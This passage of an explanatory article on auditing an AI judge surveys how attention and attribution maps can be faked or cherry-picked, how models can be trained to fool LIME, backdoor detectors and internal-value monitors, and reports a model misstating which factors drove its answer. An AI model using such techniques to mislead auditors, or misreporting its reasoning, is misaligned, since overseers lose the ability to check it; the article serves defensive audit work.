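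Some tests that remove text also failed, because they used the gradients to decide what to remove. One popular test deletes the lowest-scoring words until the prediction changes, then treats the remaining words as important. On film reviews, altering the gradients raised the share of common words among those remaining from 21.7% to 61.5%. This is another reason to choose which passages to remove or edit before looking at any map.

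### LIME, SHAP and the detection of tests

The LIME method makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. It doesn't use the model's internal values, so misleading gradients can't affect it. But it has another weakness: its altered copies often look unlike real data.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, exploited this with a model that predicted reoffending from race alone on real records, but from an unrelated feature on inputs that looked like LIME's altered copies. LIME credited the unrelated feature in 100% of cases, so the attack both hid the model's use of race and displayed a false explanation. Slack and colleagues describe the same weakness in SHAP but give figures only for LIME. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Slack's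 group that fooled both methods.

An auditor of text should use test files that could pass for real ones. Changing "14 days" to "30 days", for example, leaves an ordinary set of terms. AT2 hides a random half of the tokens to fit its coefficients, and a dishonest judge could probably recognise a file altered that way as a test.

Slack and colleagues also manipulated an automated search for the smallest change that would get a person a better outcome. On data about crime in different communities, the search found that two groups needed changes of nearly the same size, so the model looked fair. After a small hidden adjustment to the favoured group's records, the changes this group needed became 2.3 to 20 times smaller, depending on the search method. The manipulation worked by leading the search to a different answer. This result is less of a threat to the edit tests described earlier, because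 an auditor who picks the edit by hand doesn't rely on such a search.

### Inputs that change the map

Someone without access to the model's training can sometimes alter the map by altering the input. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) summarises the early results. Some researchers made small changes to inputs that kept the prediction the same but produced a map they had chosen, or one as different as possible from the original. Others changed the prediction while keeping the map close to the original.

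Two studies from 2026 extend this to newer kinds of model. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) made barely visible changes to images for CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. In their main tests, no probability moved by more than 0.004 on average. They also compared the patches the maps highlighted most before and after the changes, scoring the overlap from 0 (no patches in common) to 1 (the same patches). The overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on one set of images, 0.56 to 0.61 on another and 0.73 to 0.87 on a third.

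These shifts are partial, since an overlap of 0.45 means that roughly 62% of the top patches stayed the same, and an overlap of 0.87 means that about 93% did. Images altered for one CLIP model also shifted the maps of other CLIP models, usually less strongly (overlaps of 0.59 to 0.86).

Babadi and Karimipour say that their method steers the map to a chosen place. In one of their own comparisons, however, a version without the part meant to move the map changed the top patches more (an overlap of 0.72) than the full version did (0.79). Some of the movement may therefore be a side effect of making any change to the image.

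Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, tested three models that detect AI-generated music. They altered 100 recordings so that two kinds of attribution map changed while the predictions stayed the same. Their least audible alterations had median scores of 4.15 to 4.89 out of 5 on an automatic measure of sound quality. The study reports the maps' vulnerability mainly by ranking the models, so it is better evidence that the maps can change than of how much they change.

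Changes to text are harder to hide, because anyone can read an extra word or a misspelling. The vendor in the shop's case could still add text to the draft reply that changes where the judge attends, and neither 2026 study shows how well this would work. The auditor's best protection is to keep the exact input and read it. If any text doesn't belong in the reply, running the judge again without it would also show whether it affected the map or the verdict.

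### Choosing what the auditor sees

A supplier can mislead an auditor without altering any maps by disclosing only the favorable ones. Suppose 60% of the judge's maps highlight the right passage, and the supplier hands over 50 maps that all do. If the auditor had drawn 50 verdicts at random, the chance that all their maps would highlight the right passage would have been less than one in a billion. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from a complete log.

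A developer could also mislead an auditor through the choice of method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which studies methods for tracing outputs to training data, warns that people acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim and ignore negative results from other methods. The reporting checklist from Sarpong and Commey would help an auditor reproduce a map, but a list of the settings used doesn't show how many others the developer tried.

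A developer can also get a convenient result by training many reasonable models and keeping the one that gives it. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from editing a finished model's internal numbers. In both cases, the model is still as accurate as its competitors. The table shows which of the two methods an auditor could detect with increasing access, where each row adds to the access in the row above.

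| The auditor receives | Edited model | Cherry-picked model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Freedom to test the model with any input | Passes | Passes |
| Training data and code | Detected | Passes |
| A plan for choosing the model, registered in advance | Detected | Detected |

Chou and colleagues reached these results by argument rather than experiment. They assume that developers describe their work vaguely but avoid outright lies, which could bring penalties. The cherry-picked model passes the third test because its code and data are genuine and rerunning them produces the same model, so only the discarded models would reveal the selection.

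In experiments on four standard datasets about credit, income and reoffending, Chou and colleagues could reverse nearly any single decision by editing the model, with almost no loss of performance. Cherry-picking reversed fewer decisions. Among models within 1% of the best one's error score, they could find one that reversed the decision for 4.6% to 48.5% of people, depending on the dataset. When the models also had to do well on several other measures, including one of fairness, the range fell to between 3.4% and 35.0%.

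Chou and colleagues then examined 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, and 11 court rulings, in ten areas such as insurance, hiring and forensic DNA analysis. Every area requires some documentation, and in most, regulators or courts can ask to test the model. None requires a plan to be registered in advance, although some researchers register one voluntarily.

These experiments used tabular data and changed decisions, so they don't measure how far cherry-picking could improve a language model's attention maps. But cherry-picking is clearly possible, because Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention on some tasks varies widely between training runs. A supplier could train several equally accurate judges and sell the one with the most convincing maps, and every document about it would be true. Against this kind of selection, testing the model with chosen inputs is more useful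 than the table suggests, because edit tests don't rely on the maps.

### Defences and their limits

#### Running the computation

An auditor who computes the maps can rule out forgery. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that a model owner who computes them instead might explain a different model from the one that made the prediction, or choose whichever settings of the explanation method give the most convenient result.

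Yadav and colleagues designed a system for owners who will not hand over their model. The owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which ties them to one model without revealing it. Each explanation then comes with a proof that a stated version of LIME produced it from that model. Creating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds, but the models were small neural networks and random forests, which are far simpler than an AI judge.

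A correct computation can still produce a misleading explanation. If the owner of Slack and colleagues' race-based model used this system, every proof would be valid, but LIME would still attribute the model's decisions to the unrelated feature. Similarly, an auditor who ran Pruthi and colleagues' models would get accurate readings of attention weights that training had made misleading.

Masking is an exception because its guarantee holds however the owner trained the model. But it can show only that the evaluator did not use the masked content.

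#### Fresh test cases

The test files have to be new to the supplier. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied audits that use cryptography to prove a model's accuracy or fairness without revealing the model. When the supplier knew the audit data in advance, it could produce a model that scored over 99% on that data and less than 30% on new samples of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

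The cryptography worked as intended in these attacks. The provider doctored the training data and then trained the model on it as declared, so a proof of training would not have revealed the tampering. Simple statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data did not reveal it either.

Luck and colleagues conclude that audit data must be independent of both the model and its training data. For the shop, the supplier should commit to one version of the judge before the auditor writes the planted rules and edited files. The auditor should use files the supplier hasn't seen and send them through the same channel as ordinary customer replies, so that nothing marks them as a test. Chou and colleagues also recommend that firms keep dated versions of their models, which would let an auditor rerun a disputed verdict on the version of the judge that gave it.

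#### Several unlike methods

Wang and colleagues advise using several methods that are as different as possible, because each deception tends to target one family of methods. Baniecki and Biecek describe an altered image that fooled one attribution method, while the average of several methods was less affected. Wang and colleagues did not know whether a single model could fool every method at once.

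Disagreement between attribution methods is only weak evidence that someone has altered the maps, since the methods often disagree about unaltered models too. The most useful second method for an audit is one that doesn't produce a map, such as editing a passage and checking whether the verdict changes accordingly. If the maps highlight the 14-day passage but edits to it never change the verdict, the auditor has good reason to distrust the maps.

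The auditor also has to test content that the evidence presents as irrelevant. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro read about two job interviews and concluded that John, rather than Helen, was good at maths. Its answer depended on gender, qualifications and the framing of the question. However, the model reported that gender and qualifications had zero importance, and it exaggerated the importance of two factors that had no effect. An audit that tested factors in proportion to their reported importance would rarely or never have tested gender. The paper proposes giving every factor a minimum chance of being tested, whatever the model reports. An auditor could apply the same rule to passages with low scores on an attention or attribution map.

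#### Training records

Complete training code would show that the owner had trained the judge to change its maps, but it might not reveal cherry-picking or doctored training data.

An auditor can't rely on inspecting the finished model to find the alteration, which Wang and colleagues think would be hard to detect among the model's parameters. Retraining the suspect model might remove the deception, but it would also change the model, so the auditor couldn't tell from a new map whether the old one had been false.

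#### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that works against unprepared attackers may fail once they know about it. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) tested this with classifiers that give a written explanation with each label. A check on whether the explanation fitted the text was a strong signal of backdoors on five tasks when the attacker hadn't planned for it. The signal was much weaker when the attacker also disguised the explanations, and a second check recovered only part of the loss. The paper calls explanations "useful traces, not certificates". Developers can also train models to evade detectors that read their internal values, so inspecting the judge's internal values doesn't eliminate the problem.

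To measure a false-pass rate that covers dishonest owners, the auditor could ask an independent team to build judges that ignore the target content but produce convincing maps, then count how many of the judges' verdicts pass the audit. None of the studies above did this with an AI judge, and the rate would cover only the kinds of deception the team tried.

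## Writing an audit finding that the evidence supports

The table gives the strongest claim the auditor can make about the shop's judge from each kind of evidence. In the table, "the passage" means the 14-day rule.

| Evidence | Strongest claim | What the auditor has to assume | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input log | The passage was in the text that the judge received. | The log is complete and nobody altered it. | The operator's records |
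| Attention map | In this run, the chosen heads gave the passage this share of their attention. | The auditor chose the heads in advance, and the run used the original model and input. | The model itself and the exact input |
| Calibrated attention score | Among test verdicts with a score this high, this percentage depended on the passage. | New files resemble the test files, and nobody trained the judge to raise the score. | The model itself, plus results from removing or editing text |
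| Internal intervention | Changing these internal values changes the verdict on these files. | The model could produce such values in normal use, and the result holds for new files. | The ability to change values during a run |
| Counterfactual test | On files like these, the verdict follows the passage's content at this rate. | The edits are correct, and the judge doesn't treat test files differently. | The ability to send files to the judge |
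| Masking | The masked text could not have affected this verdict. | The mask covers every route, and the information appears nowhere else in the input. | Control of the software that runs the model |

None of these claims uses the word "considered", because readers may take it to mean that the judge weighed the passage correctly. "Received", "attended to" and "depends on" are safer, provided that the auditor uses each one only where the evidence supports it.

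The input log is most useful when the passage is missing. If the 14-day rule wasn't in the file, the judge can't have compared the reply with that rule.

A finding should also include enough detail for someone else to check it. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a system that reviews clinical trial reports and lists what it checked, the value it found, the value it expected and where the problem is. For one of the shop's edited files, the entry might record that the return period in clause 4 was changed to 30 days, that the expected answer was "supported" and that the judge answered "unsupported".

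### An invented audit

In this invented example, the judge checked 50,000 draft replies last quarter. The auditor takes the complete log, keeps the files whose correct verdict depends on one return period, and draws 300 at random. The auditor then makes two separate versions of each file, one with an edit that reverses the correct verdict and one with a neutral rewording. Before running the test, the auditor records how to interpret each possible result, as Shah and colleagues did, and adopts their rule that an unreadable reply counts against the judge.

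| Edit | Verdicts that changed | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive passage | 246 of 300 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Neutral rewording | 9 of 300 | 3% | 1.6% to 5.6% |
| Difference | | 79 points | 74 to 83 points |

The intervals for the two rates use Wilson's formula, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

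Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate and *n* is the number of files. Khanbayov and Kurban call the difference between the two rates the Verdict Grounding Score. Its interval combines the two Wilson intervals, assuming that changes after one edit are unrelated to changes after the other.

If the shop's contract requires verdicts to follow the decisive passage at least 90% of the time, the judge fails, because the whole interval is below 90%. If the contract requires 80%, the auditor can't confirm that the judge meets it, even though the estimate is 82%, because about half of the plausible rates are below 80% or barely above it. The auditor would need a larger sample to decide.

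#### The 54 failures

The judge kept its verdict in 54 files after the decisive passage changed. The auditor has access to the model, so she first computes a calibrated attention score for the edited passage in each file. She then looks for a cause using the tests from earlier sections: checking the edit, changing other copies of the rule, comparing the verdict's probability before and after the edit, and running the judge without the terms.

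| Cause that the auditor found | High attention score | Low attention score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file gave the period a second time | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| The edit left the old verdict correct | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| The probability moved, but too little to change the verdict | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| The judge gives the same verdict without the terms | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| No cause found | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| All failures | 23 | 31 | 54 |

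In this example, the scores help the auditor decide what to test first. A low score makes it more likely that the judge relied on a second copy or prior knowledge, so the auditor starts by searching the file for another copy and running the judge without the file. A high score suggests that the judge's attention heads attended to the new number but something else determined the verdict, so the auditor starts by checking the edit and the verdict's probability. Nobody has measured how well attention separates these causes in real judges, and real scores would probably separate them less clearly than these invented ones.

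The 23 verdicts with high scores didn't follow the edit, so the auditor can't count them as successes on the grounds that the judge "did look at the passage". They are evidence against relying on the score. An audit that used the score alone would have passed 23 of the 54 verdicts that didn't follow the passage, or 43% (interval 30% to 56%).

The auditor should correct the rate for the five faulty edits only after checking the edits behind the 246 successes as well. Dropping bad cases from the failures alone would raise the rate to 246 of 295, or 83%, even though some edits behind the successes may also be faulty. The 14 files with a second copy should stay in the main result. The auditor can add that the verdict changed in all 14 once both copies changed, which supports a claim about the fact but not about that particular passage.

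The finding might then read:

> We changed the decisive return period in 300 randomly chosen files from last quarter. The judge's verdict followed the change in 246 (82%; 95% confidence interval 77% to 86%). A neutral rewording changed 9 verdicts (3%). Of the 54 failures, 14 involved a second copy of the period and 14 have no known cause. These results apply to this version of the judge and to files with one decisive return period.

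### What 300 clean cases would show

Even if the judge had followed the edit in all 300 files, the auditor couldn't report a failure rate of zero. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent files would be $(1-p)^{300}$. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the auditor could rule out only rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. A 1% rate would mean 500 failures among the judge's 50,000 replies, if every reply were of the kind that the auditor tested.

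A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of cases. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes its use in emergency medicine, where researchers estimate the risk of harms they haven't yet observed. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. One failure in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%.

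The standard textbook interval, which assumes normally distributed errors, doesn't work here because it runs from 0% to 0% when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations with 100 cases that intervals of this kind, meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, did so only 92.5% of the time. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. Wilson intervals and Jeffreys intervals, which are Bayesian, also did best on simulated yes-or-no data in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

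All of this arithmetic assumes independent cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, show how much information is lost when errors go together. They studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation $\rho$ of about 0.21, and calculated the equivalent number of independent judges as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The formula that showed the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones also applies to groups of similar files. If the shop's 300 files covered 30 products with ten files each, and failures on the same product had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide as much information as about 107 independent files. Finding no failures would then rule out only failure rates above 2.8%.

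Correlated errors also matter if the auditor asks several AI models to check the edits. In the same study, three leading models from different companies were 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

The limit applies only to cases like the ones tested, under the same settings. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) sampled a model's answers at two temperatures (settings that control how random the output is) and found no harmful answers at one and four at the other. Similarly, an auditor can't use a clean audit of return periods to infer an error rate for warranty disputes, or for a supplier's next version of the judge.

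### One verdict or the judge in general

A customer may dispute one verdict, such as the judge's approval of a reply on 3 March. If the auditor has no other information and the disputed file is typical, 82% is a fair estimate of the chance that the verdict follows the decisive passage, but the auditor can't report that estimate as a finding that it does.

To test the disputed file itself, the auditor should run the original and an edited copy several times each. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests and found that a single run matched the majority of 20 runs only 92.5% of the time. Reaching 95% agreement took at least three runs. Judges may be more or less stable, but a single rerun is a weak basis for a finding about a disputed verdict.

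If all ten runs with 14 days give "unsupported" and all ten with 30 days give "supported", the auditor can write that this version of the judge, given this file, bases its verdict on the stated period. This finding is still about new runs. Attention weights that the operator saved on 3 March have the advantage of recording the original run. They can show that a set of heads attended to the passage during that run, but not that the verdict would have changed without it. If the supplier has since withdrawn that version of the judge and nobody saved the attention weights, the auditor can certify only what the judge received and report how often later versions follow such passages.

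### Uses that need no certificate

Much of the value of attention evidence comes from jobs where a mistake costs only some extra work.

An auditor can use low AT2 scores on the expected passage to choose which of the 50,000 verdicts to examine first, as suggested earlier. The auditor also needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, because verdicts chosen for their low scores aren't representative. The report shouldn't present a verdict's selection for review as a finding. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) treats the first AI screening in its website audit as a "process state, not final quality judgment" and requires documented human review before any public claim about a page.

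Attention can also point to text that nobody expected to matter, and the auditor can then test that text by editing or removing it. A short list of passages may cover most of what matters. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only 11% of its source kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source. But they chose that 11% by its relevance to the claims, so the result doesn't show that attention would pick the same text.

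When the supplier updates the judge, the auditor can run a fixed set of files through both versions and compare the share of attention on the target passages. A large shift is a reason to repeat the edit tests early, though it doesn't prove that the judge's behaviour changed. The edit tests still need a regular schedule because behaviour can change while attention stays stable.

Even as a supplement, internal evidence can make a report look better supported than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter language model write audit reports on 60 policy passages, each with several kinds of evidence. Some reports drew on signals from inside another model, such as labels for its internal features. Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5.

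| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected text and notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal signals | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

The reports with internal signals cited more evidence (10.1 items on average, against 3.9) but were less well grounded. Supplying both kinds of evidence made the reports slightly more useful, though that may be because the writer had about seven times as many items as with the text evidence alone.

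Yoo also swapped in internal signals from the wrong case without telling the model. In 39 of the 60 resulting reports, the policy analysis was good but the use of evidence was bad, and only 3 of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. These signals weren't attention maps, and a larger model or a human auditor might have detected the swap. But the same test is easy to run with attention maps. If an auditor's conclusion stays the same when someone substitutes the map from another file, the map wasn't supporting the conclusion.

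### What formal proofs certify

Researchers who verify software use "certify" to mean proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set, which is a stricter standard than a measured error rate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents such proofs for 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. The models read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

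These models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copy what they attend to. Attention does explain the answer here, and the researchers used that to shorten their proofs. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs established its accuracy exactly, at 99.92% on average. A proof based on how the models work guaranteed about 98% with roughly 33,000 times less computation. Proofs that checked still less needed about 16 times less computation again, but the best of them guaranteed only 83%.

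For any model with this architecture, the method computes a number from the weights and proves that the model's accuracy is at least that high. A dishonest supplier therefore can't train a model to defeat the method, because doing so would only lower the guaranteed number. But the guarantee is about accuracy, so even this method doesn't certify that a model "considered" a particular input. The approach also gets harder as models get larger. Any part of a model that the explanation leaves out counts as noise, and the proof has to assume the worst about how noise from different parts combines, so the guaranteed number can fall to almost nothing even when the real noise is small.

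*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later work has extended these proofs to models trained on modular addition and other group operations, and that the main bottleneck is writing the proofs by hand. Other researchers certify circuits. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver, a program that either proves a claim or finds a counterexample, to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a simple reference program on every input in a specified set. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits that provably agree with the full model over a range of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that such methods still work only on small models.

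#### A certificate for attention itself

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to certifying an attention map. Its method calculates upper and lower limits on each attention weight as the numbers that represent the input vary slightly, then finds the smallest total attention that the chosen evidence tokens could receive. Because the weights add up to 1, upper limits on the other tokens can raise this minimum. For example, if the evidence's own limits are 0.2 and 0.6, but the only two other tokens can receive at most 0.3 and 0.4, the evidence must receive at least 0.3.

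The method shows differences between heads that a single attention map would miss. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2 small as attending to repeated names. The certificate showed that tiny changes to the input numbers would not change the first head's most-attended token in any of the 60 test sentences, but it could show this for the second head in only 1.7% of sentences.

But this certificate would help the shop's auditor very little. The input changes in the main tests were about 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the guarantee doesn't cover replacing a single word, let alone "14" with "30". In the first layer of an even smaller model, the method did cover the range between five paraphrases of a sentence. In deeper layers, part of the calculation relies on sampling plus a safety margin. Certifying one input to a 355-million-parameter model took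 about 45 minutes. Above all, the method certifies how much attention the evidence receives, but the verdict may not depend on that attention.

### What records and explanations have to contain

Auditors and courts currently start by asking for records, which are far from proofs of this kind. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test of whether a record of an AI agent's actions can answer a yes-or-no question about a specific event. The record needs a typing, which links the event to the legally relevant category. It also needs the relation the question is about, such as whether one item came from another or whether someone had authority at the time.

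In Janssen's example, one agent reads confidential documents about a deal and another sends a message to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted. Even a tamper-proof log of the two actions can't show whether the message contained information from the documents. To show that, the log would have to mark the documents as confidential and trace what passed from one agent to the other.

For the disputed reply of 3 March, the record would have to identify the 14-day passage as the rule in force for those headphones and show that the verdict depended on it. An ordinary input log does neither. The auditor can label the passage as the rule in force and store the results of an edit test to show the dependence. An attention map shows only that some heads attended to the passage, which doesn't establish that the verdict depended on it.

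Janssen claims only that both features are necessary. A record can have them and still be false or incomplete. The criterion covers only findings about particular events, so it doesn't apply to the 82% rate. Auditors can't answer a question from a record that lacks the necessary information. This is close to a truism, but it is still useful because several existing frameworks don't require that information. On Janssen's reading, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 govern how an organisation works without specifying what a record of a single decision should contain. Janssen has published a plan to test the criterion with expert panels, but no results yet.

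Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that others can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. It doesn't mention attention weights or require proof of what influenced an output. The requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. All the Act's rules were originally due to be in force by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it, citing delays in preparing the technical standards. A judge of returns policies is probably not a high-risk system, though a similar judge that screened job applicants could be.

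Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people affected by certain high-risk systems also have a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article doesn't specify how closely the explanation has to match the model's computation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer group BEUC, argues that the explanation should also cover the specific data used and how the system reached the outcome.

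EU data protection law already goes further for some automated decisions. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The resulting judgment, summarised in the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), requires the company responsible to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A convincing explanation that misdescribed the system would presumably fail this requirement.

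The court also held that merely handing over an algorithm isn't enough. An unexplained attention map probably wouldn't be enough either. The court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of information a counterfactual test provides. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. An auditor appointed by such a body might therefore see an AI judge's internal values that the customer could not.
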